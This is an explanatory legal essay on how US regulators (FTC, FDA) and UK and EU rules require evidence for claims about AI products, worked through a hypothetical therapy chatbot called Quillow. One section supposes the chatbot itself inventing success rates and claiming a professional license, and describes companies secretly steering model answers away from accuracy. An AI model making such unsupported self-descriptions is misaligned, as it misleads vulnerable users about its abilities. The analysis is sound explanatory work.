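# Substantiating Claims About What AI Products Can Do and Achieve

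## What kinds of claims are made about AI products, and what does it mean to substantiate one?

Substantiation is the evidence that an advertiser must already have when it makes an objective claim about a product. American regulators and courts developed this requirement in cases about mouthwash, diet aids and fruit juice, and they now apply the same principles to software. Substantiation has become a pressing issue for artificial intelligence because companies claim their AI products can detect, diagnose, advise or heal, and the products generate similar statements about themselves.

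Two federal agencies and the state attorneys general police these claims in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices and takes the lead on advertising. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices and takes the lead on what their labels claim. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, can sue under their states' consumer-protection laws, sometimes jointly with the FTC.

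### Four statements about one chatbot

Suppose a company sells a therapy chatbot called Quillow by subscription to people with anxiety. Its website says that Quillow recognizes distress with 95 percent accuracy, reduces anxiety, is as good as a therapist, and is clinically proven. Evidence that would settle one of these claims can leave the others unsupported, though a hurried reader may take all four to mean that Quillow works.

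The accuracy figure is a capability claim, meaning a claim about what a product can do. It can be true even if no user feels better. To substantiate it, the company needs to have competent people label a set of messages without seeing Quillow's answers, then count how often Quillow's labels match theirs. The messages must resemble what real users type, because accuracy can differ on other kinds of text. Workado, an Arizona company, advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025), the FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content put the figure at 53 percent; random guessing would score about 50 percent on an even mix of human and machine text.

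"Reduces anxiety" is an outcome claim, a statement that using a product brings a result. A perfect score on the accuracy test can't substantiate it, because Quillow could spot every distressed message and still reply in a way that leaves the user just as anxious. The company has to measure users' anxiety, and measuring it before and after they use Quillow isn't enough, because some would have improved anyway and some improve because they expect to. The latter is the placebo effect, a benefit that comes from believing one is receiving help rather than from what the treatment contains.

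A randomized controlled trial (RCT) is the standard way around both problems. Researchers randomly assign people to the product or to a comparison group, then compare the two groups at the end. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to put down to chance is evidence that the product caused it. The FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which explains the law to businesses but is not legally binding, gives the example of a 90-day trial of a protein shake in 200 people with osteoarthritis. Those who drink the shake improve significantly from where they started, but those who drink the placebo improve by about as much, so the seller can't use the trial to support a claim that the shake works.

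The trial must also have tested the benefit that the ad claims. In another of the staff's examples, an ad says brain-training software is "clinically proven to improve memory" and shows a man looking for his keys. The trial found real gains on three laboratory tasks of working memory, which is the ability to hold and manipulate things like numbers in mind for a short time. Forgetting where the keys are is a different kind of memory failure, and nobody had tested whether the software reduces it.

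"As good as a therapist" is an equivalence claim, meaning that a product performs as well as a human professional. Even an excellent trial of Quillow against a waiting list would provide no evidence for this claim, because it would include no therapists, and two treatments can both beat waiting while one is far better than the other. The company would need to compare Quillow with therapists, on similar clients and the same outcomes, and decide beforehand how small a gap counts as "as good". It would also have to specify which part of a therapist's work it means. A product's nickname can imply an equivalence claim too. DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer", and a January 2025 FTC order addressed what the agency alleged were deceptive claims about its abilities, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes.

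"Clinically proven" is an establishment claim, which is a statement about the evidence itself. The term comes from case law. In *POM Wonderful, LLC v. FTC* (2015), a dispute over pomegranate juice, the federal appeals court in Washington contrasted establishment claims with "efficacy claims", which suggest that a product works without suggesting that this has been scientifically proven. Capability, outcome and equivalence claims would normally count as efficacy claims, though a figure as exact as 95 percent arguably implies that somebody ran a test. An advertiser that names a particular kind of proof must have that proof, while one that uses a general phrase like "medically proven" must have enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community.

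An establishment claim can be false even when the product works. FTC staff give the hypothetical example of a seller who advertises "Nobel Prize-Winning" research when the prize was for an unrelated use of the ingredient. The claim is deceptive even if the seller has good evidence from other trials.

The juice case shows how a claim of proof can go wrong. An early, small study of patients with narrowed neck arteries reported that a measure of plaque fell by up to 30 percent in those who drank the juice for a year, while it rose by 9 percent in the comparison group. Two later, larger randomized studies, one with 73 people and one with 289, were complete by 2006, and neither found a statistically significant difference between juice and placebo. In 2007 the company was still distributing a brochure that described the juice as "proven to promote cardiovascular health", and in 2008 and 2009 it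 spent $1 million on a campaign built around the early findings, including the 30 percent figure. The company reported that figure correctly, but a reader would still have come away with a false idea of what the research as a whole had found.

### The test for deception

Federal law bans deceptive practices without defining them. In its Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC (1983) drew three elements from decades of cases. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the consumer it would mislead must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to find a customer who was deceived. It also doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive, because what counts is how consumers understand the ad.

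The test covers only reasonable interpretations, so a company isn't liable for every eccentric reading of its claims. Under an old decision the FTC quoted, a baker may call pastry Danish even though a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But when a seller targets a particular group, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would react. Its example was terminally ill people, who may be especially open to exaggerated promises of a cure. By the same logic, Quillow's claims would be judged by how a reasonable person who is anxious and looking for relief would understand them.

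Materiality is rarely hard to establish for a health product, because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material.

The FTC generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously, along with matters of taste and honest opinion, so the company might defend "as good as a therapist" as sales talk. But this exception is narrow. One seller argued that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was mere puffery, and lost because the phrase reinforced other inflated claims about how the antenna compared with its rivals. The FTC can also challenge an opinion when a listener would reasonably hear it as a statement of fact. People would probably hear a comparison with a therapist that way on a page that also includes an accuracy percentage and the words "clinically proven".

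The four statements so far are all express claims, which the company makes outright. An implied claim is one that readers reasonably infer from an ad's words and images, and the advertiser is just as responsible for it. If an ad reports that 90 percent of cardiologists take a certain vitamin, FTC staff expect readers to conclude that the vitamin is good for the heart. Pictures of people in lab coats with microscopes can amount to an implied claim of clinical proof. Quillow's company could delete "reduces anxiety" from its site and still make the same claim with photographs of a woman looking frantic and then smiling, with the caption "three weeks later".

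For this reason the agency judges an ad by its net impression, the overall message a reasonable consumer takes from its words, name, images and layout together. The FTC's 1983 statement quotes case law to describe this as viewing "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". If an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. According to the court in *POM Wonderful*, at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers must take the false meaning from the ad.

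Net impression is also why disclaimers often fail. In an FTC staff guidance example close to Quillow's situation, an app's description promises that flashing lights from a phone will be the "salvation" of people with acne. Just below, in type of the same size, it says the app is for entertainment only and does not treat any medical condition. Although the disclaimer is easy to see, it fails because it contradicts a plain claim, and a disclosure can only clarify an ambiguous one. Softer wording doesn't help much either. FTC staff consider "may" and "helps" inadequate qualifiers, and expect consumers to take "promising" as praise.

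Leaving something out can deceive too. Staff describe a weight-loss supplement that beat a placebo in a proper trial in which both groups were also dieting and exercising. The ad has to mention the diet and exercise. By the same reasoning, if everyone in Quillow's trial had also been seeing a counselor, its ads would have to mention the counseling.

### Why a true claim can still be unlawful

If the company had no evidence that Quillow reduces anxiety when it put that claim on its website, it broke the law, even if the claim is true.

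The FTC (1984) explained in its policy statement on substantiation that a company making an objective claim tells buyers that the product does what the ad promises, and also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the promise. That basis matters to buyers, who would rely less on the claim if they knew the company had none. A company that makes the claim without evidence therefore misleads buyers about its evidence, even if the product later turns out to work as promised.

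Timing follows from this. If Quillow's company advertises in January and completes a successful trial in June, the January ads remain unlawful. In practice the June trial would still matter. The agency can take later evidence into account when it decides whether a case is worth bringing, when it assesses whether the earlier evidence was adequate, and when it settles how broad an order to impose. It called a complaint "often inappropriate" where later evidence proves the claim true. What it won't allow is for a company to build its case from scratch after the fact. (If the charge is that a claim was false, and not merely unsupported, the date of the evidence makes no difference.)

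Research costs money, so a strict rule may keep true and useful information from the public. When the FTC decides what counts as a reasonable basis for a claim, it therefore weighs the benefit of a truthful claim, the cost of testing it, and the harm a false one would do. The seller must still have some evidence before making the claim, and is usually far better placed to test a chatbot than a subscriber is.

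### The company, the reviewer and the model

A claim about Quillow can reach a customer from three directions, and the company's own website is the simple one.

The second speaker is a third party, such as a reviewer, a reseller or a satisfied customer. In another of the FTC staff's examples, a company pays a blogger to try its supplement, and the blogger writes that it cures acid reflux. The company is liable for that statement even though it never mentions acid reflux itself. A seller also can't use customers' stories as a substitute for evidence. If customers honestly report that an app ended their insomnia within a week, its maker still needs proper trials to support the claim. The FTC has also acted against ad agencies, distributors, retailers and expert endorsers who took part in deceptive marketing.

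The third source of claims is the model itself. For example, a user asks Quillow whether it can help with panic attacks, and it generates the answer that most people feel better within two weeks. This is an outcome claim, and quite possibly nobody at the company wrote it, approved it or knows it exists. A self-description is text a model generates about its own abilities, credentials or completed work.

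Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that at an event on September 25, 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objected to human-sounding language about AI agents as a way for companies to escape liability, and compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do. It would be natural to extend his remark to what a chatbot says about itself, but he was talking about software that takes actions, following several security incidents.

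Enforcement also has limits. In 2024 the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, and the agency vacated the order after Ferguson became chair. But Rytr's customers would have been the ones deceiving other people, whereas Quillow's reply goes to its own subscriber and is about its own product.

Regulators face a harder problem when an AI product makes false statements that its company didn't intend. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). When asking for public comment, the FTC (2026) explained its premise that AI companies make explicit and implicit representations about how effective their systems are and what tasks they suit. On that view, a company that secretly steers its system's answers toward a goal other than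 accuracy may be deceiving its customers. Inside Privacy points out that the proposal treats hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of the limits of the technology, as generally less of a concern than deliberate steering. A company whose chatbot invents a success rate could try to use that distinction as a defense, and the proposal doesn't settle whether the defense would succeed. The problem is more serious when a chatbot claims to hold a professional license.

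Unlike an advertising slogan, a model's description of itself can include a degree of confidence for each task, which researchers can check against results. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. For example, it gets about 80 percent of tasks right when its stated confidence is 80 percent. A model can be well calibrated without being good at the tasks, as when its stated confidence is 60 percent and it succeeds six times in ten.

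### How cases end

Most companies never test these principles before a judge. [comment]

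## How much evidence must be held before a health or professional service is advertised?

The statute behind the FTC's advertising cases bans deception but doesn't specify how much proof a claim needs. The agency began to fill that gap in 1972, in a case over Pfizer's advertising claim that one of its products would anesthetize the nerves in sunburned skin. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FTC decided that a company needs support for a statement like that before making it. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review comment on the decision, describes how the agency would now challenge unsupported claims as harmful in themselves, in addition to responding when consumers complained of fraud.

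The decision called for a "reasonable basis" and listed six factors for judging whether an advertiser has one. The FTC kept the list in its 1984 policy statement, which covers services as well as goods, so the rule applies to a tax adviser or a therapy chatbot. The agency generally does not apply the list to establishment claims such as "clinically proven".

### The six Pfizer factors

The first factor is the type of product. Products that affect health or safety need relatively strong evidence, so Quillow, the imaginary chatbot for anxious people, needs stronger evidence than a chatbot that recommends films.

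The type of claim matters because buyers can check some promises themselves. Anyone can find out in a minute whether Quillow works without an internet connection. It's much harder to tell whether Quillow lowers anxiety, because anxiety rises and falls on its own and people tend to look for help when they feel worst. FTC staff apply a stricter standard to claims about conditions that vary naturally and claims of benefits that a placebo effect could explain, and anxiety claims fall into both categories.

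The agency often weighs the benefit of a truthful claim together with the cost of proving it. In one of the staff's examples, a company wants to say that its supplement helps people keep good vision into old age. A trial would take at least ten years. Two large observational studies, in which researchers follow people's habits without assigning them, show a strong association in people over 70, and the association has a plausible biological explanation. If experts accept such evidence and nothing contradicts it, the company can make the claim without a trial. This example would be little help to Quillow's company, because a trial of an anxiety app can finish in weeks.

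Cost alone is a poor excuse for not running a trial. The pomegranate-juice company argued that trials were too great a burden to require of food sellers. Judge Srinivasan (2015), writing for the court in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, observed that the company and its owners had sponsored dozens of studies, including several randomized controlled trials. An advertiser that can't afford a trial can claim less and disclose the limits of its evidence.

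Staff next consider the harm a false claim would do. They count both the subscription fee a customer loses on a useless chatbot and the far greater loss that could follow if someone uses it in place of treatment for severe depression. The same reasoning would apply to a legal service whose customers might miss a filing deadline because they trusted it.

The last factor, what experts in the field consider reasonable, often decides how many trials a company needs and of what kind. In the juice case, medical researchers told the FTC that specialists in cardiology and urology would want randomized, placebo-controlled trials before accepting that a product treats or prevents disease. Some of these experts had given dietary advice with no trial behind it, as the company pointed out, but they distinguished between advising people on the best available evidence and stating that research has established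 a causal link. FTC staff later made the same distinction in an example about brain training, a field in which the agency had already acted against Lumosity. In the example, a seller can't support its program by quoting a medical institution's advice to stay mentally active.

None of the factors has a fixed weight, so a company can't calculate in advance how much evidence it will need. The experts in the juice case wanted two RCTs for the heart claims but thought one could be enough for the prostate and erectile claims. In older cases about painkillers, the FTC required two trials before a company could claim to beat a rival, partly because pain is subjective and comparing treatments makes that problem worse. Anxiety is also subjective, and "as good as a therapist" is a comparison, so Quillow's company would be wise to plan for more than one trial if it wants to keep that claim.

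### What a health trial has to get right

In December 2022, FTC staff published the *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, replacing a 1998 guide to supplement advertising. The new guidance draws on more than 200 cases and extends the advice to all health-related products, including apps.

For a health claim, the staff interpret "reasonable basis" as competent and reliable scientific evidence. Experts in the relevant condition must have conducted and evaluated the tests or studies objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The research must also be good enough and plentiful enough to show that the claim is true in light of all other reliable findings.

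Staff generally expect this evidence to include randomized controlled trials in people. They set no minimum number of trials, but a second one by independent researchers strengthens the evidence because it makes a hidden flaw in the first less likely to explain the result. Animal and laboratory studies can serve only as background. Observational studies can replace a trial only where a trial isn't feasible and experts accept them instead.

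Under the guidance, an RCT must be well run, and the first requirement is a control group. In the juice company's prostate study, 46 men who had already been treated for cancer drank the juice every day. The study measured how fast their tumor cells were growing by the time a blood marker called PSA took to double, which lengthened from 15 months to 54. The company advertised this result, but the study had no control group, and its lead researcher noted that doubling time commonly lengthens after surgery or radiation, whether or not patients drink the juice.

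Blinding means keeping people from knowing who received the real treatment. Staff want both participants and researchers blinded, because either can unintentionally bias the results. Participants are hard to blind in a chatbot study, since they know whether they're talking to one. Where full blinding isn't feasible, staff ask for as much as possible. Quillow's researchers could give the comparison group a chatbot that offers friendly conversation but no therapy, and have assessors rate everyone's anxiety without knowing who used which chatbot.

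Researchers should also name their main outcomes before they begin. Staff give the example of a brain-stimulation device tested on people with depression using eight measures. The treatment group did significantly better on one measure and no better on the other seven. The usual threshold for statistical significance allows a 5 percent chance of a false positive on each measure. If the eight measures were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. Measures of depression overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5 percent. The seller did not correct for this, so it can't rely on its one good result.

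The juice company did something similar with a study of 53 men with erectile dysfunction. The researchers used a validated 15-question scale and an unvalidated single question. On the scale, the juice and the placebo were almost indistinguishable, and a difference at least as large would occur by chance nearly three times in four. On the single question, 47 percent of the men reported improvement with juice and 32 percent with placebo, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The company's press release mentioned both measures but gave results only for the single question.

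Dropouts can reverse a finding, so staff favor an intention-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone the researchers assigned to each group. Suppose 100 people start using Quillow and 60 give up. Of the 40 who remain, 30 improve, and the company reports a success rate of 75 percent. In a comparison group of 100, 95 people stay and 38 of them improve, a rate of 40 percent. If the researchers count everyone who started, and cautiously treat those who left as not improved, Quillow's rate falls to 30 percent and the comparison group's to 38 percent.

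A real difference can also be too small to matter. For example, if scores on a 0-to-21 anxiety questionnaire have a standard deviation of about 5 points, a half-point difference between two groups of 1,000 people could be statistically significant, yet few users would notice it. Staff require the benefit to be clinically meaningful, but they set no threshold and defer to the standards of each field.

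The trial must also match the product on sale. Staff describe a company that cites good trials of a plant extract but sells an extract made by a different process, with a different chemical profile. The trials can't support the claim by themselves, because the difference may change the effect. Software raises a similar problem, which the staff don't discuss. If Quillow's company ran its trial on one language model and has since switched to another, the users in the trial were arguably talking to a different product. The amount of retesting needed after a change of model would presumably depend, again, on what experts in the field think.

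### Why satisfied customers and small print don't help

Many app companies have no trial but plenty of happy users, and collecting those users' stories in a survey doesn't turn them into evidence. In one of the staff's examples, a supplement seller accurately reports that more than 75 percent of surveyed customers noticed better memory. Staff still treat the answers as anecdotes because the survey has no comparison group. A survey of current subscribers is weaker still, because people who got nothing out of an app have often stopped using it. Doctors' impressions of their own patients also count as anecdotes.

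Testimonials can mislead even when the product works. In another example, a woman truthfully reports that she lost 16 pounds in eight weeks on a supplement, but in a sound trial, users lost an average of 5 pounds and people on placebo lost 1. A footnote saying "results not typical" doesn't help, because readers still won't know how much less to expect. Printing the two averages prominently beside her quotation would probably help.

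The acne app described earlier failed because its disclaimer contradicted its main claim. Quillow's company would have the same problem if it promised relief from panic attacks and added that the app "is not intended to treat any condition". Placement also matters, because staff regard a disclosure behind a hyperlink as avoidable. They cite a weight-loss seller who surrounds its product with medical imagery and admits only in its terms and conditions that nobody has run a clinical study.

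The "significant minority" test also applies to disclosures. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a note in the guidance puts such a minority at between 10 and 22 percent of consumers in past cases. A disclosure that leaves one reader in five misled may therefore not be enough.

In the juice case, the FTC said it might have reached a different result if the ads had stated that the evidence was inconclusive. Srinivasan confirmed that a company can advertise on evidence weaker than an RCT if it effectively discloses the limits, though few marketing departments will want to print such a disclosure.

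### Do the staff ask for more than the law does?

Industry lawyers objected to the guidance as soon as it came out. In *Misguided* (2022), Kelley Drye accused the FTC of replacing a flexible standard with one suited to drugs. The firm had a stake in the argument because it represented a supplement maker, Quincy Bioscience, in litigation over the staff's positions. Under the 1998 guide, the agency had no fixed formula for the number or type of studies and considered all forms of research. Kelley Drye claimed that only RCTs would now suffice.

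The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association of more than 180 supplement and food-ingredient companies, asked the FTC to correct the guidance. In its *Petition to Clarify Certain Aspects of Health Products Compliance Guidance*, it argued that Congress deliberately set a looser standard for supplements than for drugs, and that a strict RCT rule would exceed even what the FDA requires for drug approval. It also pointed out that the definition of acceptable evidence had changed. The older wording included "other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the relevant area", while the 2022 version refers to tests and studies by experts in the specific condition.

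The council's best example of findings established without an RCT is vitamin B12. In 1926 an uncontrolled study of 45 patients with pernicious anemia found that a diet with liver and other meat reversed the disease. Scientists isolated B12 as the substance responsible in 1948, and later laboratory work showed its role in nerves and energy metabolism.

That history shows that RCTs aren't the only way to learn whether a treatment works, but it does little to justify advertising an anxiety app without one. Untreated pernicious anemia doesn't normally clear up by itself, so a recovery after a change of diet is strong evidence even without a control group. Improvement after using an anxiety app is weaker evidence, because anxiety often eases without treatment. Much of the council's legal argument wouldn't apply to the app either, because it relies on statutes about food and supplements that don't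 cover software.

The juice decision is the best test of these objections, and it partly supports each side. The FTC had ordered the company not to claim that its products treat or prevent any disease without at least two RCTs. Srinivasan upheld a requirement of one RCT but not two. The company's claims had been deceptive without an RCT to support them, so requiring one in future was closely tied to preventing more deception. The court also rejected the argument that the FTC should have used formal rulemaking before applying the standard.

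The court struck down the FTC's blanket requirement of two trials. Under the First Amendment, a restriction on truthful advertising must be a reasonable fit for its purpose, and the court found that the FTC hadn't shown that this one was. Judge Srinivasan gave the example of a large, flawless trial that every expert regards as conclusive and that a wealth of other research supports. Even then, the order would have barred the company from telling consumers about the benefit unless it called the evidence inconclusive. The FTC could still require two trials where it had specific reasons.

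Neither the FTC nor the court decided what evidence a company needs for a general health claim, such as one about well-being. For these claims, the order required competent and reliable scientific evidence but did not mention RCTs. The Washington Legal Foundation (2015), a critic of the agency, read the decision as a sign that courts might be very reluctant to require RCTs for general health and nutrition claims.

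The 2022 guidance applies its expectation to all "health-related benefits," and the critics have a point that the juice decision doesn't support going that far. Keller and Heckman, in *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules*, also objected that the staff had skipped over expert opinion and the Pfizer factors altogether. This objection is weaker, because the guidance lists the factors and gives great weight to the norms of each field. It also accepts observational evidence in the vision example. Kelley Drye's claim that only RCTs are sufficient therefore overstates the staff's position, though a company without one would be taking a considerable risk.

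Kelley Drye also complained that discouraging analyses outside a study's original plan ignores accidental discoveries such as penicillin and Viagra. But staff accept that such analyses can identify questions for further study. They object to advertising an unexpected finding before anyone has tested it again.

Kelley Drye had a stronger argument based on a court case that Bayer won over its digestive-health claims for a probiotic, for which Bayer had relied on regular reviews of clinical studies. FTC staff play down that decision because it concerned whether Bayer had violated an earlier order. The firm responds that the order used the same phrase, "competent and reliable scientific evidence," so the court's reading of it still matters.

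For Quillow, the dispute matters most at the boundary between disease and everyday life. The juice decision clearly covers a claim to treat an anxiety disorder, which needs at least one good RCT, but the court left open what evidence is needed for a claim to help people unwind after work.

### The guidance in late 2026

The guidance has survived its most direct challenge so far, partly because it isn't binding. Xlear, a company that makes nasal sprays, asked a federal court in Utah to declare that the FTC Act doesn't require companies to substantiate their claims, or at least doesn't require RCTs. The FTC had sued Xlear in 2021 over claims that its spray prevented and treated COVID-19, then dropped the case in March 2025. *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed* (Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xlear relied on *Loper Bright*, a Supreme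 Court decision that reduced the deference courts give to agencies' readings of statutes. Xlear argued that Congress had banned deceptive claims but not unsubstantiated ones.

Judge David Barlow dismissed the suit on July 27, 2026, without deciding whether Xlear was right. The company had no live dispute with the FTC, and the guidance didn't order it to do anything. Tushnet (2026), in *challenge to FTC's substantiation requirement isn't yet ripe*, reports that the judge treated the 1984 policy statement, like the guidance, as a general statement of policy without the force of law. A company will probably raise Xlear's argument again in its own defense. Tushnet thinks the argument is already ripe in cases about gender-affirming care before a federal court in Texas.

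Gordon and colleagues described the FTC's 2022 guidance as intact in August 2026, but political pressure on it continues. Alliance for Natural Health USA's *Petition for Issuance of Orders Limiting FTC Enforcement Discretion* (2025), filed that June by Xlear and two other organizations, asked the agency to limit its enforcement against health claims. In September 2026 the agency withdrew a 2021 statement on data breaches by health apps. The withdrawal didn't affect the 2022 guidance, but the FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* (2026) cites a policy of avoiding unnecessary guidance, which the agency could one day apply to the 2022 guidance.

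Meanwhile, the FTC has kept bringing cases. *FTC finalizes TruHeight order over supplement growth claims* (Stern, 2026) reports that the sellers of a supplement said to make children taller agreed in July 2026 to pay $750,000. A few months earlier, *FTC Developments Impacting Healthcare Enforcement and False Advertising Challenges* (Debevoise, 2026) described the agency's stance on health claims as aggressive and pointed to a new healthcare task force. If the FTC withdrew the guidance, companies would lose a useful set of examples, but the Pfizer factors and the juice decision would remain.

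### Lawyers, therapists and the rules abroad

Human professionals have their own advertising rules. Rule 7.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct bans false or misleading communications about a lawyer's services, though it binds lawyers only where a state has adopted it. Under the official comment, an unsubstantiated comparison with other lawyers may be misleading if it is specific enough for a reasonable person to think that the lawyer could substantiate it. A firm could probably call itself "the friendliest firm in town" without evidence, but it would need figures to claim that "our clients win custody 20 percent more often."

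The comment also warns that a truthful account of past victories can mislead if it makes people expect the same result regardless of the facts of their own case. This is close to the FTC's position on the woman who lost 16 pounds. But the bar's rule requires nothing comparable to an RCT and governs only lawyers. A company that sells legal software answers to the FTC, whose orders about AI tools outside health have used the looser phrase "competent and reliable evidence".

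The 2017 version of the American Psychological Association's ethics code bars psychologists from asking current therapy clients for testimonials, because those clients are vulnerable to undue influence. App companies don't face this restriction, so an app can ask an anxious user for a five-star rating during a bad week.

Britain's rule on timing resembles the American one. Under the advertising code that the Advertising Standards Authority applies, marketers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. For health claims, the code calls for trials on people where relevant. A company can make medical claims for a device only if the device carries the proper regulatory marking, so a good trial isn't enough. Marketers also can't offer diagnosis or treatment for conditions that need medical supervision unless a suitably qualified professional supervises it. That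 would be a serious obstacle to advertising an unsupervised chatbot as a treatment for severe depression.

Article 12 of the European Union's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires member states to let their courts or authorities demand evidence that a trader's factual claims are accurate, where that seems appropriate in the circumstances. If the trader provides no evidence, or too little, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate. The directive also bans outright any false claim that a product can cure illness.

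Article 12 contains no requirement to hold the evidence on the day the ad runs. A company that finished its trial after launching its campaign could still produce the results when an authority asked, while in the United States it would already have broken the law. The European rule is stricter in other respects, since a trader may lose simply by failing to answer. Xlear complained that the American system shifts the burden of proof to the advertiser in much the same way, but the Utah court didn't decide that question.

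### Three wordings for Quillow

Suppose Quillow's company wants to avoid trouble and is choosing between "may help with stress", "clinically tested" and "reduces anxiety".

The words "may" and "help" in "may help with stress" do little to reduce the evidence the company needs. Staff expect readers to understand that Quillow relieves stress, so the company should have an RCT in which users' stress fell by a meaningful amount compared with a control group, on a validated measure. Since everyday stress isn't a disease, the company could argue that the juice decision allows weaker evidence if experts in the field would accept it. It would lose that argument if it discussed panic attacks elsewhere on the page. Staff describe a supplement called "Cold Away", whose ad mentions only a healthy nose and throat in winter but still conveys that the product prevents colds.

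If the company has no trial, it can describe what the app contains. "Includes ten breathing exercises" is a capability claim, and the company can substantiate it by showing that the app has those exercises.

"Clinically tested" can be literally true of a product that failed its test. Staff expect readers to infer that the test succeeded, so the company needs favorable results strong enough to satisfy scientists in the field. The high cost of a trial generally doesn't lower that standard. Testing one ingredient may not be enough either. In the staff's example, the maker of a sports drink advertised as having a "clinically tested ingredient" should ask experts whether they would want a test of the drink itself. For Quillow, the ingredient might be cognitive behavioral therapy, a well-studied treatment that works on patterns of thought and behavior. Trials in which human therapists delivered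 it don't show that a chatbot can deliver it.

"Reduces anxiety" doesn't mention research, but it needs at least as much evidence as either of the other phrases, because the company is promising a specific effect on something that can be an illness. The company should have at least one well-run RCT of Quillow in people like its customers, with anxiety chosen as the main outcome before the trial began and dropouts included in the analysis. If anxiety specialists would want a second trial before believing the first, the company needs that too. If it promises lasting relief, the trial must have followed people long enough to test that.

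## When does a health claim make software a medical device, and what proof is then required?

Claiming that Quillow treats an anxiety disorder would almost certainly make it a medical device under American law. Even if the company had a good trial, the FDA would want to see it before the product went on sale. The FTC, by contrast, lets companies judge their own evidence and steps in afterwards if it disagrees.

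### Intended use

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device mainly by its purpose. A product meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease can be a device, even if it is an app. In 2016 Congress excluded software meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. Whether a recorded breathing exercise is a device can therefore depend on what its maker offers it for.

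Lawyers call this purpose the product's intended use. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, defines the term as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labeling. "Objective" means the FDA can infer the intent from what the company says and how it designed and distributes the product, and doesn't have to accept the company's own account of what it had in mind.

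Whether software is a medical device usually depends on what the company says it does. Suppose the website for an app called Quillow says "Quillow helps you unwind after work." That claim is about stress, not a disease, so Quillow is probably not a device. If the company changes the sentence to "Quillow helps treat anxiety disorders," it is claiming a medical purpose, and the app becomes a device even though its code is the same. Changing the sentence back may not undo this if the app still leads users through a course of treatment for panic disorder, because an app's design is also evidence of its purpose.

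In *FDA Perspective*, Guerrieri (2025) used three apps to illustrate the FDA's approach. The first, which sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress and promote a positive outlook, isn't a device. The second gives people diagnosed with anxiety a "Skill of the Day", a coping technique to use when anxiety rises. It may well be a device, but the FDA considers the risk low and doesn't currently intend to enforce the requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The third provides computerized behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders alongside clinician-supervised treatment, and the FDA actively regulates it.

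The tip and the skill could be the same breathing exercise, but the maker of the "Skill of the Day" app offers it to people with a diagnosis. The therapy app provides part of the treatment itself. These distinctions are easier to apply to an app with a fixed menu than to Quillow, which could offer a cheerful tip, a coping skill and something very like therapy in one conversation.

### What the January 2026 guidance allows

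On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its policy on general wellness products, which are low-risk products that promote healthy living without claiming to diagnose or treat a disease. Under *General Wellness* (2026), the agency doesn't intend to examine whether such products are devices or, if they are, whether they meet device requirements. The guidance isn't binding, but companies rely on it heavily.

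A wellness claim need not mention disease. The guidance accepts claims to promote relaxation, manage stress, boost self-esteem, sharpen concentration, track sleep or improve the flow of "qi" energy. It excludes claims to treat an eating disorder, to help treat an anxiety disorder, or to diagnose or treat autism with a computer game.

A wellness claim can also name a disease, but only to say that healthy choices may reduce the risk of the disease or help people live well with it. The link between those choices and the disease must be generally accepted, with support in peer-reviewed publications or official statements from professional organizations. The FDA's examples include software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which, "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety."

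Many anxious readers would struggle to tell that sentence from a promise to relieve anxiety. The FTC judges an ad by its net impression, so an app maker whose wording avoids FDA review could still need a randomized trial.

The product must also be low risk, however its claims are worded. The guidance excludes anything invasive or implanted and any technology that could harm people without specific safeguards. It also advises makers to consider whether the FDA already regulates products of the same type. The FDA regulates computerized behavioral therapy, so Quillow's company would have a weak case if it sold a structured course of therapy as stress management. The guidance doesn't discuss chatbots. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a tracker on the website of the app maker Veisund, notes that the guidance never mentions AI.

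Much of the new text concerns wearable sensors. Under it, a product no longer counts as a wellness product if its advertising, user interface or functionality includes treatment guidance or a claim of "clinical equivalence" or "clinical accuracy". It is unclear how far this passage applies to chatbots. On a plain reading, though, it would be risky for a wellness app to use the slogan "as good as a therapist", or for Quillow to offer in a reply to treat a user's panic disorder.

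A company can't present wellness status as an endorsement either. The guidance states that coverage by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software the same day. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that the guidance covers tools that help health professionals who can review the reasoning behind a recommendation, so the maker of a chatbot that talks directly to patients cannot rely on it.

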